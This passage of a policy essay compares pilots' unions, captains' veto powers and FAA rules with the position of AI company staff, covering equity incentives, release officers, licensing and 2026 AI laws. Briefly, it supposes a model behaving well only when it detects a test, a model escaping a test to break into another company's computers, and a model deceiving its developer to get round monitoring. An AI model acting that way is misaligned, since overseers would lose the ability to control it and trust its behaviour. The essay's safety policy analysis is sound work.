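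The staff may not have been choosing money over safety, either. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's later review, concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the dismissal. The letter shows that AI staff can act together very quickly when their pay and loyalties favor the same choice. A safety dispute would often bring pay and loyalty into conflict, and the letter is weak evidence of what staff would do then.

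It does show that staff with equity can defeat a body that has none. OpenAI's independent directors held no shares in the company, so that profit would not sway them. Anthropic has a similar safeguard in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and choose a majority of the board. Non-founder employees hold a special class of shares with votes on a narrow set of issues, and thezvi concludes from the filing that they and the founders can together overrule the Trust. ALPA has no comparable power over an airline's board, let alone over the regulator.

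### OpenAI's exit terms

Equity can also keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024 it became public that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. If they refused, its documents allowed it to cancel their vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, though by his own account he expected to lose equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

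Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that the provision should not have been in the documents. The company removed it, told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise bound both sides.

But the company could still put pressure on people through its control over share sales. While a company is private, former employees may own shares that they have no practical way to sell unless the company lets them join a sale it arranges. OpenAI has since admitted former employees to several sales, although Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 sale was open only to people who had spent at least two years at the company. A stock market listing largely ends this control. Once the restrictions on sales expire, a former Anthropic employee with vested shares can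 sell them through a broker, whatever the company thinks of the employee's opinions.

The change protected only vested equity. Staff who resign over a safety concern, or are dismissed for raising one, normally still lose their unvested equity unless their contracts say otherwise. An employee whose equity vests over four years therefore nearly always has a strong reason to delay resigning until the next portion vests.

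### When pilots owned the airline

Pilots have also sometimes held large amounts of equity, so it is possible to test whether shares change how their union behaves. In July 1994 employees of United Airlines took 55 per cent of its parent company in return for nearly $5 billion in pay cuts and other concessions over several years. The pilots, represented by ALPA, received the largest part, about a quarter of the company. The pilots' and machinists' unions each gained a seat on the board, while the flight attendants' union stayed out of the plan. A trust held the shares until employees retired or left, so pilots could not sell whenever the price was high.

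Ownership gave the union more say in business decisions. The pilots' opposition helped persuade United not to bid for a rival, USAir, in 1995. But owning stock did not make the pilots act like ordinary shareholders. When their contract came up for renewal in 2000, many declined to fly voluntary overtime during the summer, and United cancelled thousands of flights. The pilots then won immediate raises of more than 20 per cent. United filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, and the stock that employees still held lost almost all its value.

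The pilots' choice in 2000 made financial sense even though they owned a quarter of United. They received all of the extra pay but shared the resulting loss in share value with the other owners. On a rough calculation, each extra dollar of pay cost the pilots as a group about 25 cents in equity.

United's pilots were willing to hurt the share price because they got higher wages for it. A pause in AI development would hurt the share price without paying the staff anything, and most of the benefit would go to other people. The United case shows that a union whose members own shares can still fight the company over pay, but it is much weaker evidence that such a union would fight the company on the public's behalf.

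The wage dispute can't show whether share ownership made United's pilots more reluctant to refuse flights or report hazards. Finding out would require comparing their refusals, reports and grievances before and after 1994 with those of pilots at a similar airline without such a plan. Even a finding that nothing changed would be hard to apply to AI companies, because a pilot who owns shares in the airline still has to fly the aircraft, and hardly anyone would risk a crash to protect the share price.

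### Does wealth make staff independent?

Equity plausibly makes AI staff freer to speak out than pilots are. A captain who loses her job may struggle to pay the mortgage, while a researcher who has sold $10 million of shares never needs to work again. In the calculation above, selling $3 million out of $4 million of equity lowers an employee's threshold for supporting a pause from 5 points to 2, because the money from the sale no longer depends on the company. Researchers' scarcity also makes them freer to speak out. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes some of the industry's highest-paid scientists openly clashing with their employers. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and attacked the company's safety practices in September 2026, about two months before the IPO, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

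But the argument only works for people who sell, and selling early has been expensive. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged a sale in which staff and other holders could sell shares at about $25.91. By the close of the first day of trading in November, each of those shares was worth nearly four times as much. The Information reported that the staff sale fell short of the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors wanted to buy, perhaps because some employees expected a better price after the IPO. The Chinese financial site 金融界 relayed that report in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Employees who waited made much more money, but they also depended on the company for longer.

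Few seem to have used their wealth to leave. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reported that Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said Anthropic had lost very few employees and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. Benson has an interest in the market for such shares, and people may also stay because they like the work or believe in it. But his explanation fits the incentives, at least for staff with a lot still to vest.

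Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026), employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity with a three-to-one company match, while later arrivals can pledge up to a quarter with a one-to-one match. People who give away most of their money are clearly not motivated only by personal gain, which could make their warnings more credible.

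A pledge doesn't remove the employee's interest in a high share price, because the value of the gift depends on that price until the charity sells the shares. An employee who has promised $10 million of shares to a malaria charity may feel worse about a 10 per cent fall than one who was going to buy a larger house, because the fall means fewer lives saved. If the pledge is matched three to one, also in shares, the charity loses four times as much. This employee sees harm to others both in carrying on and in stopping, and the pledge adds to the case for carrying on. Selling the shares and giving away the proceeds would avoid the problem.

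Pilots have financial interests too. They gain from the 1,500-hour rule, some airlines pay them a share of the profits, and a pilot near the top of a seniority list would lose a lot if the airline failed. But their largest financial interests rarely conflict with the safety of a particular flight, whereas AI staff can face such a conflict over every decision to delay a model.

Staff could partly change this by bargaining, unlike the lack of physical danger. A union could ask for more cash and fewer shares, for vesting to continue when someone resigns over a documented safety concern, or for former employees to have equal access to share sales. Members might well reject trading shares for cash. Anyone at Anthropic who had done so at the April price would have missed most of the gain by November, and a union that had negotiated the trade would have had to justify it to its members.

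## The pilot's licence and the authority to refuse a flight

A manager may order a pilot to make an unsafe flight even if the pilot gains nothing from it. US law lets the captain refuse. Every airline pilot holds a certificate from the FAA, and the captain also has legal command of the aircraft, while AI staff have no such certificate or authority.

### What the certificate does

An airline cannot lower the standard of competence that a pilot's certificate sets. The FAA's *pilot certification and qualification requirements for air carrier operations* (2013) states that the 2010 act passed after the Colgan Air crash directed the agency to require all airline pilots to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade, by 2 August 2013. First officers could previously fly passengers with a lower-grade certificate. Republic Airways had to ask the FAA for an exemption from the new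 requirements. An AI company, by contrast, decides for itself who is competent to test a model for dangerous abilities.

The certificate also makes pilots personally answerable to the state. After a flight from Miami in May 2008, the FAA tried to suspend the pilots' certificates for 180 days each, alleging they had flown an Airbus A320 with two spoilers (panels that reduce lift) not working on each wing. A law judge at the NTSB, which hears such cases, found the charge unproven. But a captain who gives in to a manager and flies a faulty aircraft risks losing the right to fly for any airline, which is usually worse than an argument with the manager.

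The airline also can't easily replace a captain who refuses. *§ 121.383 Airman* in the Code of Federal Regulations prohibits it from using a pilot without a current FAA certificate, so it has to find another qualified captain, who is answerable in the same way. If a researcher at an AI company refuses a task, the company can give it to a colleague, a contractor or an AI system. Talented researchers are scarce, but no law prevents the company from replacing one.

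The power of command comes from a separate rule, 14 CFR 91.3, which makes the pilot in command the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. The same part of the regulations makes that pilot responsible for deciding whether the aircraft is in condition for safe flight. In an in-flight emergency, the pilot may break any rule in that part as far as the emergency requires.

On an airline flight, the captain shares some of this authority with a dispatcher, an employee on the ground who helps plan the flight and then monitors it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release* requires both to sign a release before departure, and they may sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely. Under the Code's *Subpart T—Flight Operations*, the dispatcher must cancel or replan the flight if either thinks it unsafe. The FAA (2010) explained in a legal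 interpretation that these specific airline rules apply in place of the more general § 91.3, although the captain keeps the ultimate authority in flight.

A flight can depart only if the captain and the dispatcher both agree. The captain's authority is mainly a veto and doesn't include the power to make the airline fly. The dispatcher also has a veto, despite staying on the ground and facing no danger from the flight.

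### One refusal, step by step

On 15 September 2007 Captain Roger Luder was due to fly a Continental Airlines aircraft from Miami to Houston. A member of the previous crew told his co-pilot that the aircraft had met turbulence that almost "ripped the wings off" and sent a flight attendant to a clinic. These details come from a 2016 ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Continental Airlines, Incorporated v. Administrative Review Board*.

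Luder checked the aircraft's logbook and found no entry about the turbulence. Continental's manual required pilots to log severe turbulence and order an inspection, so he made the entry himself and phoned the airline's operations centre. The centre called back and ordered him to board the passengers, but he refused.

An assistant chief pilot then argued that the turbulence had been only moderate, and a maintenance manager called the report "hearsay". Luder hung up. When they rang again, he threatened to report the airline to the FAA.

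Continental could still inspect the aircraft, find another one, cancel the flight, or ask another captain to take it. That captain would have had to check the log before flying, so would probably have seen Luder's entry and faced the same decision. The airline could not lawfully dispatch the flight without a captain who believed it was safe.

It inspected the aircraft and found no defects. The flight left more than half an hour late. The following month Continental suspended Luder without pay for 21 flight hours and warned him that he could be fired for further misconduct. The suspension cost him about $3,000, and the warning was to last 18 months, according to the Department of Labor's *Decisions of the Administrative Review Board* (2012). The administrative judge who first heard the case thought that a pilot with such a warning on file would be "extremely reluctant to question airline safety".

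Continental said it had punished Luder for being unprofessional on the telephone and not following procedure. The Labor Department found that the airline had unlawfully retaliated against him for reporting a safety violation, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that finding in January 2016. The judges cited 91.3 as the source of his authority to decide that the aircraft was unsafe, which supported the conclusion that the airline had really punished him for insisting on the inspection. The ruling is unpublished, so it has little force as precedent.

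Luder needed only a reasonable belief that the rules required an inspection, and he had one even though the inspection found nothing. If airlines could punish every refusal that turned out to be unnecessary, captains would soon stop refusing.

He used his authority to get the aircraft inspected before it left Miami, but the legal dispute lasted more than eight years. He had stopped flying long before it ended, suffering from mental illness that the Labor Department blamed on the airline's treatment of him. The power to refuse a flight can protect passengers while doing little to protect the pilot, which is one reason pilots want a union's support.

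Other refusals cause less trouble. Mechanics at American Airlines decided that a door repair could wait on a flight from Orange County to Dallas, but the captain refused to take the aircraft. The airline found another one, and the flight left more than three hours late, according to a passenger's account in View from the Wing's *Safety Showdown*. Pressure to fly can continue after take-off. After Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard, the NTSB recommended that airlines stop suggesting crews continue a flight for the sake of the schedule, as an FAA circular notes.

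In October 2001 ALPA's executive board tried to strengthen the captain's position by adopting a policy that the captain's authority lasts from reporting for duty until release from duty. *Battening Down the Hatches* (Dodd 2002) reports that United and Delta had already amended their manuals. The board wanted the other airlines and the US and Canadian regulators to follow. The union can defend members who use the captain's veto and press for a wider one, though it did not create the veto.

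### Who is in command of a model launch?

Suppose an AI company is preparing to release a new model. The training team spends three months building it, then hands it to the evaluation team, which has three weeks to find out whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. One evaluator sees the model complete most of a simulated break-in and suspects it would complete the rest if she had more time to test it. Her manager reports that the model is below the company's danger threshold, "with some uncertainty".

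Another team adds a filter that blocks most dangerous requests. The security team concludes that outsiders would struggle to steal the model. A committee of senior managers reads a one-page summary from each team and recommends release, and the chief executive approves it.

Everyone involved can truthfully say that they did their job. The training team built the model and left the decision about release to others. The evaluators measured what it could do but did not decide how much risk was acceptable, and the security team considered only theft. The managers did decide, but they had seen only summaries and may never have heard about the simulated break-in. The launch doesn't need the evaluator's signature, so if she objects, her manager can ask a colleague to finish the report.

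The chief executive most resembles a captain because they can stop the launch, but they also have the strongest commercial reasons to go ahead. The equivalent in aviation would be an airline's chief executive signing the dispatch release from head office.

The moment to refuse is even less obvious when training a model. A captain can refuse a flight at the gate, before the danger begins. But a model gains abilities gradually during training, and employees may start using it inside the company long before any release. An engineer who notices something strange might be able to pause the run, but a manager can restart it a few hours later.

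Companies' safety policies fill part of this gap. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and release controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains. But a company can commit to these controls without giving any employee the power to enforce them.

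Anthropic went further by creating the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under its October 2024 policy, that officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. This resembles the rule that a captain and a dispatcher must both agree to a flight, but Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it. The company also gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, whose wealth depends on the share price far more than a captain's pay depends on any one flight.

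### The software engineering licence that few people wanted

US states license the engineers who design public works such as bridges, and an engineer who seals a drawing takes personal responsibility for it. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. Ten state licensing boards later supported a national exam, according to C+S Engineer Media's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The Texas board and two bodies linked to the IEEE, an association of electrical and computer engineers, helped develop the exam, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

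Candidates first sat the examination in 2013. Over the first five annual sittings, 81 people took it, and 19 registered for the sixth, in April 2018. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the examinations for engineering licences, reviews any examination with fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row. It decided to stop offering this one after April 2019.

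Hardly any engineers needed the licence, because most states let companies employ unlicensed engineers to design the products they sell, and software companies seldom asked for it. Pilots take their examinations because airlines may not let them fly without a licence. The small number of candidates for the engineering licence is therefore weak evidence about what a compulsory one would do, though it suggests that neither engineers nor their employers saw much value in the qualification itself.

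The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers long before the examination existed. In 1999 its governing council concluded that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. The field had not agreed on a body of knowledge that would make anyone who mastered it a safe practitioner. Critics of licensing within ACM also feared that a licence would give the public false assurance, and pointed out that the general engineering examination covered subjects most programmers had never studied.

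### New proposals to certify AI developers

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would write technical and ethical standards for different fields and discipline members who broke them. She blames bad AI systems on engineers who don't know how to build better ones or have been ordered not to. Examinations might help with the lack of knowledge, but engineers under such orders would need a professional duty that overrides their employer's instructions.

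Bellack (2026) argues in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification* that AI is destroying the traditional junior engineer's job, and that engineers' training will probably become more like that of licensed professions as a result.

Other proposals would certify the company or the model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to certify AI companies that choose to join. A certified company would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how the FAA's approval of aircraft designs could be a template for approving models. Either scheme might make AI safer, but neither would give a researcher more authority when she disagreed with her manager.

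The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes something closer to the pilot's certificate. The clearinghouse would accredit the evaluators who test AI systems, because safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. If the accreditation covered individuals, and the law required an accredited test before release, an evaluator could lose her livelihood by approving a bad test, which would give her a good reason to resist a client who wanted her to approve one.

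### Should AI staff need a licence?

At present, a researcher whose manager tells her to help release a model she thinks is dangerous can obey, argue or resign. If she held a licence, she could also reply that obeying would breach her legal duty and might end her career. Her manager would gain less by turning to a colleague, since the colleague would have the same duty. Staff at every rival company under the same law would have it too, which partly answers the fear that one company's caution only helps its competitors.

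But a duty to refuse unsafe work is vague if people don't agree on what counts as unsafe. Pilots and the FAA mostly agree on what makes an aircraft unfit to fly, whereas AI researchers disagree about which tests would reveal a dangerous model, and even about whether a model might behave well only because it has detected the test. One researcher might therefore refuse nearly everything and another nothing, and a disciplinary body would struggle to show that either was wrong. ACM's objection about the body of knowledge applies at least as strongly to AI as it did to ordinary software.

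AI also changes faster than examiners can prepare an examination. When NCEES approved the software examination, it expected to need two and a half to three years to prepare it. An AI examination that took that long would cover models that companies had already replaced several times. Examiners could concentrate on subjects that change slowly, such as statistics, computer security and the design of experiments, but somebody could pass that examination and still have poor judgement about when to stop a launch.

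Judgement is hard to test, even in aviation. In 2001 ALPA supported training pilots in crew resource management but opposed grading them on it pass-fail. According to Dodd, a union official argued that nobody could develop a suitable way to grade it. European regulators graded pilots on it anyway.

A licence would also keep some people out. Many good AI researchers trained in physics or mathematics, and some have no degree. Large companies could easily pay for the courses, but a small company or an independent researcher might not be able to. And if the profession policed itself, as Sharma proposes, its members could raise the entry requirements to protect their pay. The 1,500-hour rule for pilots raises the same suspicion.

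A licence normally certifies its holder's judgement, but *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that existing schemes have no way to account for judgement supplied by an AI system. If a model writes the safety tests and analyses the results, a licensing exam for the person who forwards the report may achieve little. The paper suggests, among other things, a credential that makes holders strictly liable (liable even without fault) for any AI output they sign. This would attach liability to the signature without settling who or what did the work.

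### A release officer with a veto

A narrower law could leave most staff unlicensed and require each frontier AI company to appoint a release officer. The company could not release a model above a certain level of capability without the officer's signature. European medicines law similarly requires a drug manufacturer to have a "qualified person" who certifies each batch before it goes on sale and is personally answerable for doing so properly.

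The airline dispatcher is a better model for a release officer at an AI company than the captain is, because the dispatcher can veto a flight without being on board. The officer would likewise need only the power to stop a release, and the chief executive could still decide against one the officer had approved. The officer's signature should mean that they personally believe the release is safe, since a form confirming that staff had finished the tests would be much easier to sign. Any refusal should stay on the model's record, as a fault stays in an aircraft's log, so that a later officer couldn't approve the same model without addressing the objection. The officer would also need a salary paid mostly in cash and protection against being dismissed for refusing.

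Even with all of this, the veto would be harder to use than a captain's because delaying a model costs much more than delaying a flight. Suppose, using invented figures for both cases, that holding an aircraft for half an hour costs $5,000 and a crash would cost $1 billion. Refusing makes sense whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 200,000. Now suppose that delaying a model for a month costs $500 million and a disaster would cost $50 billion. Refusing then makes sense only if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 100, and that assumes the delay would remove the danger completely. The release officer's threshold is 2,000 times higher than the captain's, and the officer would usually have poorer evidence. A captain can ask for many inspections that find nothing, but an officer who held back three harmless models would probably lose the support of nearly everyone in the company.

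The officer could make her decision less disruptive by refusing only part of a launch. For example, she might limit it to a few hundred customers for the first month, or insist that the company switch off one dangerous capability. A company would find a partial refusal easier to accept, and she could make it on weaker evidence.

A single release officer would also do less for a union than captains do. Any of ALPA's tens of thousands of captains can refuse a flight. The release officer would probably be a senior manager outside any union of technical staff, and the evaluator who saw the simulated break-in would still have to persuade that person to listen. The law could require a second signature from whoever led the evaluations. That would bring the decision closer to the people who know the model best, but each signer might assume that the other had checked more carefully.

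Whoever signs also needs a standard to check the model against. A qualified person compares a batch of medicine with a specification that a regulator has approved. Luder could point to the page of Continental's manual that required an inspection after severe turbulence, and federal rules obliged him to follow that manual. If a release officer had only the company's own safety policy, the company could rewrite it before the next launch.

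## A regulator whose rules staff can invoke

Anthropic made a change of this kind on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The new version dropped a pledge, in place since 2023, to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

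In January, an Anthropic employee who wanted to halt a training run could have quoted the company's pledge to her manager, but nobody outside the company could have made him honour it. By March, Anthropic had dropped the pledge. It had a serious reason, since a company that pauses alone may just let a less careful rival overtake it. Airlines can rarely give that reason, because the FAA's rules bind their competitors too.

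### What the FAA gives a pilots' union

An established regulator gives a union binding rules to cite, a forum for proposing better ones, and an enforcer to report violations to. When Captain Simonds refused to fly his last leg, the arbitrators could compare the length of his day with a 16-hour limit. Without that limit, they would have had to decide how tired a pilot must be to justify refusing a flight. Captain Luder's threat to report Continental to the FAA was serious because the agency can fine an airline or stop it from flying.

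The FAA often starts work on a major rule by setting up an advisory committee of airlines, unions and manufacturers. It then publishes a proposal that anyone can comment on. It must answer the significant comments when it issues the final rule, and a court can overturn the rule if it doesn't.

In the summer of 2009, after the Colgan Air crash, the FAA asked such a committee to rethink the limits on pilots' working hours. An ALPA pilot and an airline representative co-chaired it. The FAA proposed a rule in 2010, published the final version just over a year later, and required airlines to comply from January 2014. Pilots now get at least ten hours' rest before going on duty. They must also declare themselves fit before each flight, and if a pilot reports being too tired to continue, the airline may not keep them on duty. ALPA helped write a rule that its members can cite when they refuse to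 fly. But the committee could only advise, and the FAA exempted cargo airlines against the union's wishes.

### What AI staff can cite in December 2026

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law as of 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Staff can instead cite the European Union's AI Act and the laws of three US states. The table leaves out the clauses that protect whistleblowers.

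| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Incident reports | Start | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Strictest for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, keep it secure | Without undue delay | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; send the state quarterly summaries of the risks of using models internally | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | January 2026 | State attorney general |
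| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors of AI systems | Register and stay independent; neither law requires AI companies to have an audit | None | Registration compulsory from January 2029 | Government Operations Agency, which can refer cases to the attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus registering with the state and filing a disclosure statement | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger | January 2027 | State attorney general |
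| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | As New York | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | State attorney general |

The state laws mainly address catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The quarterly summaries that all three states require cover the danger from internal use, which release rules miss because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

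The European rules are broader. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds deadlines for incident reports. The deadlines range from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

Illinois is the only state that requires large frontier AI developers to have an independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor and the company may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private firms would be making "highly subjective determinations"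 without national standards (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). The objection has some force, but the auditor checks whether the company has a framework and follows it, which is easier than judging whether a model is safe.

California began by regulating AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that a company sued over harm from its model can point to an audit, which the law treats as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend stronger measures by mid-November. He asked them to consider placing auditors inside AI companies and creating a government-verifiable "kill switch" for frontier models.

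The duty to report incidents is narrow. Suppose a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, doing a few million dollars of damage. Under the Illinois act, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. An engineer who disagreed could argue that the developer ought to tell the state, but would struggle to show that the law required it. In his order, Newsom also asked whether California should extend incident reporting to cover loss of control.

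Enforcement is only beginning in New York. The state opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law.

Congress might still override the states. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of them, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which improves the outline's chances. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy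 Roundup*, note that the bill's Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

### Company promises with a legal penalty

The state laws usefully require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists failure to follow that framework among the violations for which the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

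The evaluator who saw a model complete most of a simulated break-in wanted more time to test it. If her company's framework promises six weeks of testing and her manager allows three, she can tell him that releasing the model after three weeks would break the law as well as the company's promise, a legal argument she could not have made before 2026.

But the company still chooses what to promise, much as if each airline could set its own limit on pilots' duty hours as long as it published the limit. If the company cuts the testing period to three weeks, it has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A rule of this kind would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

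The fines are also small. The maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, less than a tenth of the average Anthropic employee's holding at the IPO price. A company that would lose hundreds of millions of dollars by delaying a model won't delay it to avoid that fine, though it may worry more about the publicity or about a judge reading its emails.

European law gives staff stronger rules to invoke. A company has to reduce serious risks whether or not it has promised to, and the European Commission can decide that its measures are inadequate. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which is the closest any of these regulators comes to grounding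 an aircraft. An engineer in San Francisco can cite these rules if her company sells the model in Europe. But the Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, and nobody yet knows how willing it will be to do so.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 gives staff much less. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no agency can fine a company for ignoring it. Staff can embarrass an employer by quoting it, as they could with Anthropic's old pledge.

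The accord might gain some force indirectly, because New York and Illinois forbid materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If a company claimed to be honouring the accord while its auditor had seen almost nothing, an attorney general might have a case. Illinois exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company could defend a vague claim more easily than a specific one.

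### Where employees have a seat

None of the US laws gives AI companies' employees or their organisations a formal role in making safety rules, auditing companies or enforcing the law. California's SB 53 reserves places for labour organisations on a group that plans a public computing cluster, but that work has little to do with the safety of private companies' models.

New York has the most promising forum. The law creates an office called DIGIT within the state's financial regulator and lets it adopt rules. Under the state's ordinary procedure, DIGIT must publish most proposed rules and accept public comments, so a union of AI staff could comment like anyone else. DIGIT must also publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Even without a formal role, a union could influence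 that report by documenting how companies interpret "critical safety incident."

The Illinois auditor can demand documents from the company, but the act gives staff no right to speak to the auditor in private or to read the unredacted report. California's AB 1405 bars an audit firm from assigning anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. This sensibly prevents people from auditing their own work, but it also excludes many of those who know the systems best, so auditors will need some other way to learn what staff know.

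In the states, only an attorney general can seek the civil penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. Members of the public can report suspected incidents in both states, and nothing prevents a union from doing so. But Illinois officials "shall" review reports from companies and "may" review those from the public. Pilots' unions have more say in the reporting programmes they sign with airlines and the FAA, because a union representative sits on the committee that decides how to handle each report.

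The EU's AI Act goes a little further. Its advisory forum is meant to include the "social partners", the European term for unions and employers' associations. A separate scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but its members must be independent of AI companies, which rules out current staff.

Staff have had some influence on the law through their employers. Curi reports that OpenAI's researchers and other employees say they helped turn the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed the Illinois bill and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California, but it attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology. Even if the staff are right about their role, their influence depends on the company's willingness to listen, whereas ALPA can tell the FAA directly that an airline is wrong, even with the airline's representative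 present.

Organised labour can also lobby legislatures directly. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Business groups opposed the bill, but Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A union of AI researchers would represent a few thousand people at most, far fewer voters than the federation does. Its main strength would be knowledge that lawmakers can't easily get elsewhere, and it would probably do better allied with a larger union federation.

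### Could a union manage without a regulator?

ALPA's history can't settle this question because the union has always had a regulator to deal with, though a hostile one at first. Congress gave the federal government charge of air safety in 1926, five years before pilots founded ALPA.

But a union can get rules directly from an employer. Suppose staff at an AI company win a contract that requires the company to follow its safety policy as it stood on the day of signing, and to give evaluators six weeks with every major model. If a manager allows only three weeks, the union can file a grievance, and an arbitrator can order the company to wait.

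In some ways this is better than the state laws. The union can bring the case itself, without first persuading an attorney general to take it up. The company also can't change the policy before the contract expires unless the union agrees. With a clause like this, Anthropic would have had to negotiate with its staff before dropping the pledge to pause. Whether US law requires a company to bargain over such a clause is a separate question.

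The contract's weakness is that it binds only one employer. A rival that gives its evaluators only three weeks can release a similar model first, and the company with the contract may lose customers. Its managers will therefore resist the clause, and staff whose shares would lose value may too. Cargo pilots have the same problem on a smaller scale. The FAA exempted cargo airlines from its fatigue rule, so pilots who want those stricter limits have to win them one airline at a time.

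A single contract can bind several employers without a regulator. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents American screenwriters, ended a long strike with an agreement that bound all the major studios and under which AI may not write or rewrite scripts. But the studios already negotiated as a group with the writers, and frontier AI companies have no such arrangement. The writers were also protecting their own work. Staff who asked for six weeks of testing would mostly be protecting other people, and would probably find it harder to persuade colleagues to strike.

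Some parts of the safety role therefore don't require a regulator. Without one, a union can still dispute an employer's decisions in public and use a contract to back members who refuse unsafe work. Advising on rules requires someone to make them, though the laws in California and Illinois show that a legislature may be enough. A rule that applies to every competitor is the hardest thing to replace, because without one each company can say that caution would only help its rivals.

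### When a union and its employers want the same rule

A regulator can also make a union more harmful. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Unions and employers often want the same thing, so a union may not prevent capture by contradicting the employers.

In 2014 Norwegian, a low-cost airline, sought permission for its Irish subsidiary to fly to the United States. ALPA and several large US airlines fought the application for nearly three years. The union argued that Norwegian was using Ireland to escape stricter labour rules and that this could affect safety. The airlines and their pilots also stood to lose business to a cheaper competitor, so the US Department of Transportation had to assess a safety argument from people with a large financial interest in the answer. It approved the application in December 2016.

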